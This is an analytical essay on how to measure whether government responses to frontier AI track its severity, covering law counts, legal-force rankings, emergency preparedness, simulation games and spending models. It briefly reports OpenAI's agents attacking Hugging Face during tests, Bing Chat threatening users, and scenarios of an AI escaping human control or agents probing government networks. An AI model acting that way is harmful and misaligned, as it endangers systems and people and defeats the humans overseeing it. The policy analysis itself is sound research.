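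Curl and Rozenshtein do not say how many of the 150 laws concern frontier AI, but federal documents offer a rough guide. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) studied 684 proposed and enacted documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. Of these, 123 mentioned the risk that AI models might have dangerous capabilities, but only 40, or about 6%, described measures against it in any detail. If the same share applied to the states' 150 laws, about nine would do so. Only nine of the federal documents mentioned the risks that arise when AI agents interact, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

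A count also gives every law the same weight. One of the federal measures is an act on flood observation that lists AI as a possible research priority for a weather service fellowship. It counts as much as a law that binds every frontier developer.

Repeals can raise the count too. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, his predecessor's order on AI safety, and then signed Executive Order 14179, which aimed to remove barriers to AI development. Both orders are AI policy, so a running total of AI documents rose while federal oversight shrank. Bills are an even worse measure, because a single legislator can introduce one and only about one in eight of the 2025 state AI bills became law.

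Budgets show how much effort a government is making, but they mix money for promoting AI with money for controlling it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore committed S$1 billion to AI over five years and that its governance tools are not binding. A researcher who counted a government's whole AI budget as its response to risk could mistake spending on promotion for spending on control. It is better to count only the money and staff for testing, oversight and emergencies, and to compare them with the size of the industry. Global corporate investment in AI reached $252.3 billion in 2024. If a regulator's budget grows by half while investment triples, the regulator has half as much money as before for each dollar invested.

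### Powers and enforcement

Well-funded officials may still have no authority over developers. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. They coded individual provisions instead of whole laws, covering systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions, and serious incident reporting. They also recorded where they had confirmed that no rule existed.

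By July 2026, 16 of the 20 jurisdictions had addressed at least three of these subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost all the bodies that evaluate AI lacked the power to act on what they found. Prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to cover uses of an AI system as its capabilities, so officials would usually have to wait for someone to misuse a system before they could act.

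Officials may also leave their powers unused, as British factory inspectors largely did with the asbestos rules of 1931. To measure enforcement, researchers need to count inspections as well as fines, because a regulator that has issued no fines may be supervising honest companies or may not have inspected any. A lack of fines is evidence of compliance if the regulator has carried out, say, 200 inspections, but not if it has carried out none.

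The size of the penalty matters too. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company could save $5 million by breaking a rule, and the authorities detected one violation in five, the expected fine would be at most $200,000. The fine alone would not deter the company, although the bad publicity might.

### Scoring what the documents contain

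Researchers go beyond counts by reading each document and scoring how fully it deals with each risk. In an exercise posted on an online forum, one writer scored 21 prominent AI governance documents on 29 kinds of risk. A document got 0 if it did not address the risk, 1 if it only mentioned it, 2 if it contained specific provisions, and 3 if it backed them with enforcement. The 609 scores averaged 0.64, which the writer took as evidence of an enormous gap in governance.

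The average is a poor guide to how well governments cover these risks. If each of the 29 risks had one document with strict, enforced rules and the other 20 documents ignored it, every risk would be covered, yet the average score would be 3 ÷ 21, or 0.14, far lower than the actual figure. A better measure for each risk is the highest score among the documents that apply in a given country. The average also does not measure government action, because the sample includes company policies, which earned some of the highest scores. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on keeping AI under control, while the EU AI Act scored 1.3.

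The scale also combines two qualities. The first three scores depend on how specific a document is, and the last also depends on whether anyone enforces it. A detailed voluntary standard gets a 2, and so does a statute with specific duties but no penalties.

The writer published the scores with supporting excerpts, so readers can check them, but a single coder cannot show that someone else would reach the same scores. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) used four raters, who independently classified all 87 requirements in part of the EU AI Act. They agreed most about duties to keep documents and least about requirements where they had to judge whether a risk's source was specific to AI.

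Raw agreement can be misleading when most scores are zero. Researchers often correct for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each mark 90% of entries as "not addressed", they would agree on 82% of entries by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

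The closest scholarly equivalent uses AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and similar documents described in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024). The archive held over 330 documents at its launch in October 2024 and about 1,000 by March 2026. Some of the additions may be old, so researchers should plot them by each document's own date rather than the date it entered the archive.

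The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to score these documents on 24 kinds of risk, and Hung and colleagues' figures come from that work. A score of 1 means no coverage, 2 a brief mention, and 3 a detailed description of measures against the risk. The scores measure only detail, so a detailed bill that never passed can score higher than a short, binding law.

The evidence for the model's accuracy is thin. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that researchers chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the model tends to find coverage of a risk wherever a document uses the language of governance. On an older version of its map, the group warned that the model did not interpret "governance failure" accurately enough for anyone to rely on that category's high ranking. Hung and colleagues still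 list governance failure as one of the most covered risks, with 267 documents. If the errors stay constant, the scores can still show change over time, but switching to a newer model halfway through could produce a false trend.

AGORA also leaves out most general laws that apply to AI. Experts rated finance as extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30% of the documents on any group of risks mentioned it. Hung and colleagues point out that finance is already heavily regulated, so its low coverage may exaggerate the gap.

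The four main academic and institutional collections measure different things:

| Source | What it covers | What it rates or records |
|---|---|---|
| Hung and colleagues | 684 US federal documents | How often and in how much detail documents discuss a risk |
| Schwab and colleagues | Provisions in 20 jurisdictions | Which duties exist, and whether they are binding |
| Prabhakar and colleagues | All the main AI policies of eight jurisdictions | How clear and practicable the policies are on paper |
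| World Internet Conference | 24 countries | Whether public evidence shows stable arrangements on 22 indicators |

None of them measures how often authorities enforce the rules.

### A scale of legal force

To follow one government over time, a researcher can rank each measure by how firmly it obliges developers or others to act:

1. Statement: a government describes a risk or recommends action, but nobody undertakes anything specific.
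2. Voluntary commitment: companies or agencies promise specific actions and face no legal penalty for breaking the promise.
3. Binding duty: a law in force requires specific actions.
4. Enforced duty: authorities check compliance with the law and act on the breaches they find.

Because one law may contain several duties, the researcher should rank each duty separately and date it from the day it starts to apply. The date a law is signed is also worth recording, but signing does not yet oblige anyone to do anything. Like most policy scores, the ranks are ordinal.

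| Measure | Dates | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, signed by 28 countries and the EU | 2023 | Statement |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made by developers at the Seoul summit | 2024 | Voluntary commitment |
| White House accord with six technology companies | September 2026 | Voluntary commitment |
| China's rules for generative AI services | In force since August 2023 | Binding duty |
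| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Applicable since August 2025 | Binding duty |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Binding duty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Binding duty from that date |
| EU AI Act, main duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Binding duty from those dates |

These ranks are based on texts and timetables, which can show that a duty exists but not that anyone enforces it, so none is higher than "binding duty."

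The EU's rules for general-purpose models require developers to document their models and give information to the companies that build on them. Developers of models that pose systemic risks have further duties. Under the original timetable, the European Commission could not fine developers until August 2026, which gave them a year to adjust. A voluntary code of practice helps developers show that they comply.

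SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report critical safety incidents, and the largest developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues reported in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that New York and Illinois were considering bills that would make frontier developers publish safety protocols and undergo yearly outside audits. Bills have no rank on this scale, however strict they are. New York later enacted the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

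President Trump and the six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is more than a statement because it contains specific promises, but no law requires the companies to keep them.

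The UK's arrangements are also voluntary, because developers give the AI Security Institute access by agreement. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, a parliamentary committee called for comprehensive AI legislation.

China's rules show why a researcher needs to record what a duty covers as well as its rank. Besides the 2023 rules, China has binding requirements for labelling AI-generated content and for services that imitate human personalities. All of these rules oblige companies to act, but they mainly concern content and the treatment of users. A researcher could therefore learn little from a high rank about China's response to the risk that people lose control of an AI system.

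Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a statute, but Prabhakar and colleagues report that it relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure instead of penalties for companies. Most of it is therefore close to a voluntary commitment on this scale, and ranking it by its title would place it too high.

### Responses that move backwards

A government can also withdraw or weaken a measure, which a count of new laws would not show. Executive Order 14110 directed the US Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report the results of safety tests. Trump's revocation of the order removed that requirement, and the accord of September 2026 restored only voluntary oversight. The series for the federal government would therefore fall from a binding duty to a statement at most, then rise to a voluntary commitment. It would omit state laws such as California's,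 whose duties began to apply between the revocation and the accord. Another of Trump's executive orders sought to override such laws, so a federal measure may also weaken the protection that states provide.

The EU's 2026 amendment came into force on 27 July and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by 12 to 16 months. But it also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponed duties concern particular uses of AI, so the delay should not lower the EU's rank for general-purpose models.

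Critics treated the plan to amend the AI Act as a surrender to American pressure. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser acknowledge the pressure but defend revising rules as knowledge improves. They argue that nobody yet understands AI's long-term effects and that regulators should expect to correct their first attempts. This is a good argument for changing a rule that has been tried, but a weaker one for postponing a duty that has never applied, because the government has no experience of that duty to learn from. A researcher can judge whether a government is learning or retreating by checking whether new evidence prompted the change, and whether the government replaced the weakened measure with one that fits this evidence better.

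### Emergencies, secret work and company restraint

A scale of legal force is a poor measure of whether a government could handle an emergency. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) assessed US readiness in *AI Emergency Preparedness* by imagining three crises: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign power that steals a model, and users who bypass a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each crisis, they asked how the federal government would find out, what it could do, and where it would fail. Their recommendations included a hotline staffed by specialists, government auditors inside AI companies, written response plans and regular drills.

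The World Internet Conference has since assessed emergency readiness in 24 countries. Sixteen had relatively stable arrangements for monitoring risk signals as of August 2026, but only about ten had them for responding to incidents, seven for sharing warnings and holding exercises across borders, and six for reporting incidents and near misses. Many governments can therefore monitor risks but have no reliable way to get incident reports from the companies involved.

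These figures call for some caution. The conference is based in Beijing, and Chinese institutions wrote most of the report, with contributors from elsewhere. The assessment used public evidence, so it shows whether arrangements exist on paper, not whether they work. A country with a capable cybersecurity centre might also handle an AI incident well without a plan that mentions AI.

Drills would give better evidence, because an observer can time them. Suppose one government has no AI statute, but in an exercise its officials learn of a runaway system within two hours and have it shut down within six. Another has a binding rule that gives companies 15 days to report an incident, which is the normal limit under SB 53. The second government ranks higher on the scale, but the first would do better in a crisis that spreads overnight. (SB 53 has a 24-hour limit for incidents that pose an imminent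 risk of death or serious injury.)

Reporting laws can also miss a danger that builds up in small steps. Schwab and colleagues cite Gomez and colleagues, who compared SB 53 with the EU AI Act and found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. If ten companies each saw an AI agent probe a government network once, officials might never learn that it had happened ten times.

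Some government work on AI is secret. Hung and colleagues note that classified documents on national security may be missing from their data. An intelligence agency may be testing models for use in weapons or preparing to disable a hostile system, and outsiders would record no response. Researchers should score such areas as unknown rather than zero. Budget totals, parliamentary oversight reports and later inquiries can sometimes narrow the uncertainty.

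The scale also leaves out what companies do on their own. For example, Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 reduced a possible danger without any government order. An estimate of severity should include such measures because they change how much risk the public faces, but they should count as a government response only if officials helped bring them about. A government may reasonably do less while companies are careful, but it then depends on decisions that companies can reverse as soon as a competitor moves ahead.

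### Evidence that a measure is symbolic

The wording of a measure, however brief or detailed, is rarely enough to show that it is merely symbolic. Hung and colleagues found that most of the documents they studied gave a risk no more than a few sentences. They say this brevity could mean that governments acknowledge risks without turning them into workable rules, but it could also reflect a wish to stay flexible.

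Changes in company behaviour are better evidence that a government's response is substantive. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) reports that the two companies planned to switch off some products before China's rules on human-like AI took effect in July. Whatever their merits, the rules affected the companies' decisions.

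A researcher could estimate the White House accord's effect by comparing companies that signed it with companies that did not. Suppose outside auditors reviewed 40% of the signatories' new models before the accord and 70% afterwards, while the share among other companies rose from 30% to 55%. The share rose by 30 percentage points among signatories and 25 among the others, so the accord may explain only about five points of the signatories' increase. This comparison would understate the effect if the other companies copied the signatories, and with only six signatories any estimate would be rough.

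A measure can also be worthwhile when behaviour stays the same. Several large developers published safety policies before California required them to, so the new duty may have changed little at first. It would have an effect later if a company wanted to withdraw its policy and could not. Researchers should therefore look for cases in which a company obeyed a measure against its own interests. If an auditor reports a serious fault and the company delays a profitable release to fix it, the accord has some force. The accord would look symbolic if companies ignored such findings without consequence, if auditors had no access to unreleased models, or if the government never appointed anyone with the staff to read their reports.

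## Do government responses to frontier AI track its severity?

Time horizons and ranks of legal force are rough measures, but they are enough for the simplest version of the test. The table shows whether two measures of severity and two measures of response rose, fell or stayed level each year. It is an illustration, because another coder could reasonably choose different entries and because it doesn't show how large each change was.

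| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity: longest METR time horizon | Up | Up | Up | Up |
| Severity: most serious known hacking by or with a frontier model | Level | Level | Up | Up |
| EU: running total of AI measures | Up | Up | Up | Up |
| EU: strongest duty in force on frontier developers | Up | Level | Up | Level |
| US federal: running total of AI measures | Up | Up | Up | Up |
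| US federal: strongest duty in force on frontier developers | Up | Level | Down | Up |

The severity rows apply to both governments. The hacking row rises in 2025 because Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code. The policy researcher Miles Brundage writes in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* that there are many such cases. The row rises again in 2026 because of the attack on Hugging Face. A coder who also counted fraud or harm to users might mark 2024 as a rise.

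The running totals count every AI law, order, declaration and code. The rows on duties use the scale of legal force. The EU moved from nothing to a statement on that scale in 2023, when it signed the Bletchley Declaration. It passed the AI Act in 2024, but the Act's duties on general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. The US row reflects Executive Order 14110, its revocation in January 2025 and the White House accord of September 2026.

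On both severity measures, the danger rose in 2025 while the federal government's strongest duty on developers weakened. The running total of government responses rose only because it also counts orders that loosened oversight. Including the states changes the result more, because California's SB 53 put the leading American developers under a binding duty again in 2026.

Whether the EU's response tracked severity depends on how severity is measured. The response stayed the same in 2024 and 2026 while models' time horizons grew, but the EU passed its law a year before the first serious hacking case. Dating the law by its passage would also move the second rise in the EU's response from 2025 to 2024. Under any of these choices, the EU never weakened its duties on general-purpose developers and both governments took some action, but the table supports little more than that.

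### Why four years are not enough

If a coin toss decided whether a government's response rose or fell each year, the response would rise in all four years one time in sixteen. The time horizon also rose every year, so there is no year without a rise to compare. Quarterly data would give sixteen observations, but laws rarely change every quarter, so most of the new observations would repeat the old ones.

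Researchers also replaced some of the measures midway. METR has changed its tasks, so a time horizon from 2023 and one from late 2026 come from different tests. Researchers usually correct for this by running both versions on the same models. If a model has a horizon of 8 hours on the old tasks and 10 on the new ones, they can multiply the older figures by 1.25 to join the two series. That works only if the ratio is about the same for weak and strong models. Otherwise, it is safer to treat the data as two short series.

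A test based on past harm is also unfair to governments that act early. Executive Order 14110 and the AI Act both came while the hacking row was flat, so a regression of responses on earlier incidents would count them as unprompted. Researchers can avoid this by dating each response against the warnings that preceded it, but then a government gets credit for acting on warnings that prove wrong. Reporting both versions would show how much a government's record depends on which test is used.

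### How fast a rule goes out of date

Many writers on AI regulation think the difficulty is speed. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pacing problem", in which innovation moves faster than regulators can respond. The paper gives several causes. Regulators tend to act only after significant harm, they know less about AI systems than the developers do, and the risk of a system changes with its use. For example, a customer service chatbot poses little danger until people start asking it for mental health advice.

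If a law takes L months to take effect and task horizons double every d months, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(L/d) in that time. The table assumes a three-year delay and a starting model with a one-hour horizon.

| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Growth | One hour becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10 | 1,024-fold | About 26 working weeks |
| 4 months | 9 | 512-fold | About 13 working weeks |
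| 7 months | About 5 | 35-fold | Just under one working week |

Chan and colleagues report a change of similar size. In 2023 the best AI systems could complete AI research tasks only if they took a person seconds, and now they complete tasks that take experts hours to days. An increase from 30 seconds to eight hours is 960-fold, or about ten doublings.

The factor of 512 shows how far the technology may have moved from what the drafters had in mind. Because it measures task length rather than risk, it doesn't mean that a government's response should be 512 times as strong, or that it is 512 times too weak. How much the change matters depends on the rule. Rules based on a fixed number become less useful as the technology changes. For example, SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations will miss dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less computing. A duty to report serious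 incidents is much more likely to remain useful because it applies regardless of what the models can do.

Older laws can be the fastest response. The American judge Frank Easterbrook argued in 1996 that general legal principles could handle digital technology without special legislation. Currie and colleagues reject this view for AI, but their example of Italy partly supports it. Within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Italy used existing data protection law to ban it temporarily over privacy concerns. The EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply about 32 months after the release. That is quick compared with the 13 years governments took to agree on a binding treaty on CFCs, but long enough for eight doublings at one every four months.

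A government can also complete the slow part of a response before it is urgently needed. Chan and colleagues argue that if AI research began to speed itself up, progress would outpace normal policymaking, so governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. For example, if legislators needed three years to create an emergency power that officials could use within a week, creating it in advance would cut the lag after the danger became obvious from about three years to one week. The Belgian proposal for a "corona barometer" relied on the same idea.

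Such a plan needs a signal to trigger it. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, because companies use their newest systems internally first and outsiders might otherwise notice nothing. Currie and colleagues warn that delay could also lead governments to pass overly restrictive laws, if safeguards fall far enough behind to provoke a public backlash.

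### Government players in a simulated AI race

Researchers cannot rerun history, so some have simulated it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) presents lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn represents two years, in which a team chooses two policy actions, such as a treaty, a subsidy or a cyberattack, and may direct research towards more powerful or safer AI. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

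Government players usually lagged behind the technology, responding to problems that the previous generation of AI had caused. Some were still working on misinformation or data governance when companies were close to building the most advanced systems. Others took strong safety measures early and then turned to other goals. Companies were no more cautious. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay, and no team did so because of imminent safety concerns.

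Ignorance of AI among the players is unlikely to explain the lag. In at least 10 of the 43 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, where many people work on AI risk, and the others involved groups from think tanks, AI companies, insurers, universities and training courses. But the published list of groups has no category for government officials, and most players were young, educated, affluent and from Europe or North America. They may therefore have acted differently from a real cabinet, particularly China's.

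Records of the games are limited. Facilitators filled in a form describing what happened in only 17 of them. To write the paper, three facilitators reread their own notes, separately listed the patterns they remembered, and then sorted the lists together in a session led by a fourth author. Nobody coded every game for whether the governments lagged, so "usually" is not based on a count. The three had also designed the game and exchanged lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers.

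The game's design limits the inference further. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they built it so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, although they later found the pace surprisingly accurate. Governments could take only two actions every two years, which is few. The lag therefore results partly from the rules, and the games show only that well-informed players rarely overcame it. In Maor's terms, many of these players estimated the risk accurately but could do little about it.

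Changing the rules would show what caused the lag. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" of options for governing frontier AI, but excluded the games that used it from this analysis. If governments kept up better in those games, a lack of ideas was probably part of the problem. Giving some governments four actions per turn would test whether they lacked capacity.

### The case that governments are underreacting

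Brundage wrote in late 2024 that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025. In 2026, he concluded that governments had lost a year and could now hope only to avoid the worst outcomes. He objects that SB 53 makes developers publish a safety policy but does not require the policy to be good or anyone outside the company to check that the company follows it. He expects New York's RAISE Act to require more detail but not better content. He thinks the EU's law is stronger but that American political pressure could weaken its enforcement.

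His most persuasive examples concern public health and software security rather than AI laws. In 2025 governments cut public health programmes, made no major investment in ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, did not commit in advance to buying vaccines, and did little to repair the open-source software on which critical systems depend. Action in these areas would help against natural pandemics and ordinary hackers even if every warning about AI proved wrong, so a government can hardly justify neglecting them by saying that it is waiting for better evidence about AI.

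The rest of his case relies on a deadline that others may reject. He based it on a forecast that within a few years companies would almost certainly build AI that outperforms people in nearly every cognitive domain. Someone who expects this in 2045 could accept all his facts about the laws and still think governments have time. Brundage also runs AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, which is one of the remedies he recommends. The later White House accord includes a commitment to external auditors, but it is voluntary.

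### Waiting for evidence

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures they adopt on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance in AI could leave society unprepared or make the risk impossible to reduce.

People who favour waiting emphasise the harm of acting too soon. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote several of them in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* before criticising their position. In 2024 a group of Californian members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a state bill on frontier AI, because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability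 of catastrophe are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them. Seventeen researchers took a milder position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, calling for strong evidence only before a government adopts "highly committal" policies.

The venture capitalist Martin Casado gives the most useful version of the argument. He wants new rules only once people understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. If a chatbot describes a dangerous experiment that any student can find in a library, restricting the chatbot has drawbacks and prevents very little. A regulator who ignores marginal risk will overestimate the benefit of the rule.

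Casper and colleagues reply that whether to wait depends on the kind of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule such as a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence.

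Without such rules, they argue, the available evidence will make AI look safer than it is. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer might find the documents. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it was destroyed during launch in 1986.

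Casper and colleagues list 15 process goals, including registering models, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. In February 2025, they scored the EU as fully meeting nine and partly meeting five, and the United States as fully meeting one, because it had an AI safety institute. The EU's score included duties that had not yet begun to apply. A new count that included California's SB 53 would raise the US score.

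Their reply is strong against officials who wait without collecting any evidence, but weaker on the burden of collecting it. They call the unnecessary paperwork from a registration rule negligible compared with the large-scale risks of AI, but it should be compared with only the part of those risks that registration would remove. Registration removes none of the risk if no official has the time or knowledge to read the paperwork. The reply also leaves open how much evidence would justify a substantive rule, the question on which the two sides disagree most.

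### What failed warnings cost

A warning that comes too early may weaken later ones. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Anton Leicht (2024), a policy specialist, argues that campaigners have to describe dangers vividly to win support for strict rules, and that politicians remember the description but forget the qualifications. His example is AI that helps people make pathogens. Campaigners led some decision-makers to see this risk as more urgent than the evidence justified, and they lost credibility when later studies suggested that current systems added little danger. Early rules also impose burdens immediately, before their benefits appear, which helps opponents organise.

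How much a failed warning should reduce trust in the experts who gave it depends on the probability they stated. Suppose a minister thinks a group of experts is equally likely to be sound or alarmist. If the group is sound, half of the disasters it predicts will happen, and if it is alarmist, a tenth will. After three predictions fail, she should lower the chance that the experts are sound from 50% to about 15%, and the chance that their next prediction comes true from 30% to 16%. Now suppose the experts had given each disaster only a 5% chance, and the true chance is 0.5% if they are alarmist. If none of the three disasters happened, she should lower the chance that the experts are sound only from 50% to 47%. Leicht's worry is justified when listeners hear "5%" as "soon", so experts who state probabilities should also make sure that people remember the numbers.

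Events since 2024 give Leicht's argument mixed support. California passed SB 53 the year after SB 1047 failed, so the earlier fight did not prevent a frontier AI law. But Brundage describes the kind of organised opposition Leicht predicted. He says industry lobbying weakened SB 53 considerably, and that new political funding groups formed in 2025 specifically to stop AI regulation.

He advised spending the early years building government institutes with technical staff, and seeking binding rules when the risks are more tangible. He accepts that this is less convincing if severe danger arrives without smaller harms first. A second essay, Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls*, gives more reasons to doubt that governments will know when to act. Near misses rarely make front-page news. Investigators may discover AI's part in a cyberattack only after politicians have moved on. A scandal over deepfakes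 might also prompt laws on deepfakes that do nothing about more dangerous systems. If he is right, severity could rise for years without causing a response. The new institutes could help by tracing harms to AI quickly.

### AI as a normal technology

Some critics think overreaction is the greater danger. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity. They distinguish advances in AI methods from useful applications, and applications from their adoption. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because organisations and habits change slowly however quickly models improve. They want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, but oppose restricting who can build powerful models, because they think such restrictions would concentrate control of AI in a few hands.

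On this view, time horizons exaggerate severity because use lags far behind capability. The flat count of cyber incidents after the release of Claude Fable 5 is consistent with that. The Hugging Face attack is harder to explain this way because OpenAI's agents carried it out during the company's own tests, before any customer had adopted them.

Excessive caution could also delay large benefits. The economist Charles Jones analyzed a scenario in which AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a one-time risk of killing everyone. He found that people might accept a fairly large risk if AI also reduced mortality, because more people would die each year without it. This is a serious argument against a long pause, but it fits poorly with the claim that AI is a normal technology. If the benefits take decades to spread, people lose less in the near future from a year's delay, and there is more time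 to make the technology safe.

### How much spending would be justified?

Jones has also produced an explicit benchmark for spending. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks what share of income, s, society should spend on making it safer. In his model, the best share satisfies:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

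Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or around 180 times the average American's yearly consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, the right-hand side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

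That is only a rough calculation, because η and δ themselves change with spending. In the full model, each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before, and some of the risk is impossible to remove. The main assumptions are:

| Assumption | Baseline | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% over the period | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
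| Share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Length of the dangerous period | 10 years | 5–20 years |
| Value placed on future generations | None | – |

Under Jones's baseline assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Halving the initial risk lowers this to 8.3%. When Jones drew the assumptions at random from their ranges, the best level of spending averaged more than 8% of GDP, and spending at least 1% was justified in most cases. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He told his university's business school, Stanford GSB (2026), that the probability of disaster does not have to be 90% before people want to act.

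With the other assumptions at their baseline, his equation implies that the best level of spending is zero if the initial risk is below about 0.24%, or if spending a full year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk. Nobody has measured how effective such spending would be, and it may not be very effective. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion, more than all the world's companies invested in AI in 2024. It is hard to see how safety researchers could spend that much usefully next year, although governments could also spend it on vaccines or more secure software.

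Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They calculate that even if the risk of extinction is near 1%, at the bottom of the range of expert estimates, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it, and they call current underinvestment in AI safety colossal. But their calculation assumes that this spending would eliminate the risk completely, so it gives little indication of how much a given budget would reduce the risk.

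The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing that risk, but she doubts that governments value protection from extinction at the level used in these models. By her generous estimate, the United States has spent $3 billion on asteroid defence, which reduced the chance of losing its population over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. For 340 million people, that is around 4,000 expected lives saved, at about $750,000 per life. The corresponding figure in Jones is $7.5 million.

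That difference reverses the result, because Jones's baseline equation recommends spending nothing on AI risk when the value of life is one-tenth as high. But past spending is a poor standard for judging whether governments spend enough, since it would make any long-standing neglect look correct. The public also seems to want more protection than it gets. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of Americans thought NASA should not monitor asteroids that might hit the Earth or defend against them.

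She suggests that voters find small probabilities hard to judge, and that each country relies on others to spend the money. A country with a hundredth of the world's income pays the full cost of its own AI safety research, but that research protects everyone and adds little to the world's total. Its government could therefore spend almost nothing and still be acting in the national interest. If every government reasoned this way, the world would underreact even though no country had misjudged the risk.
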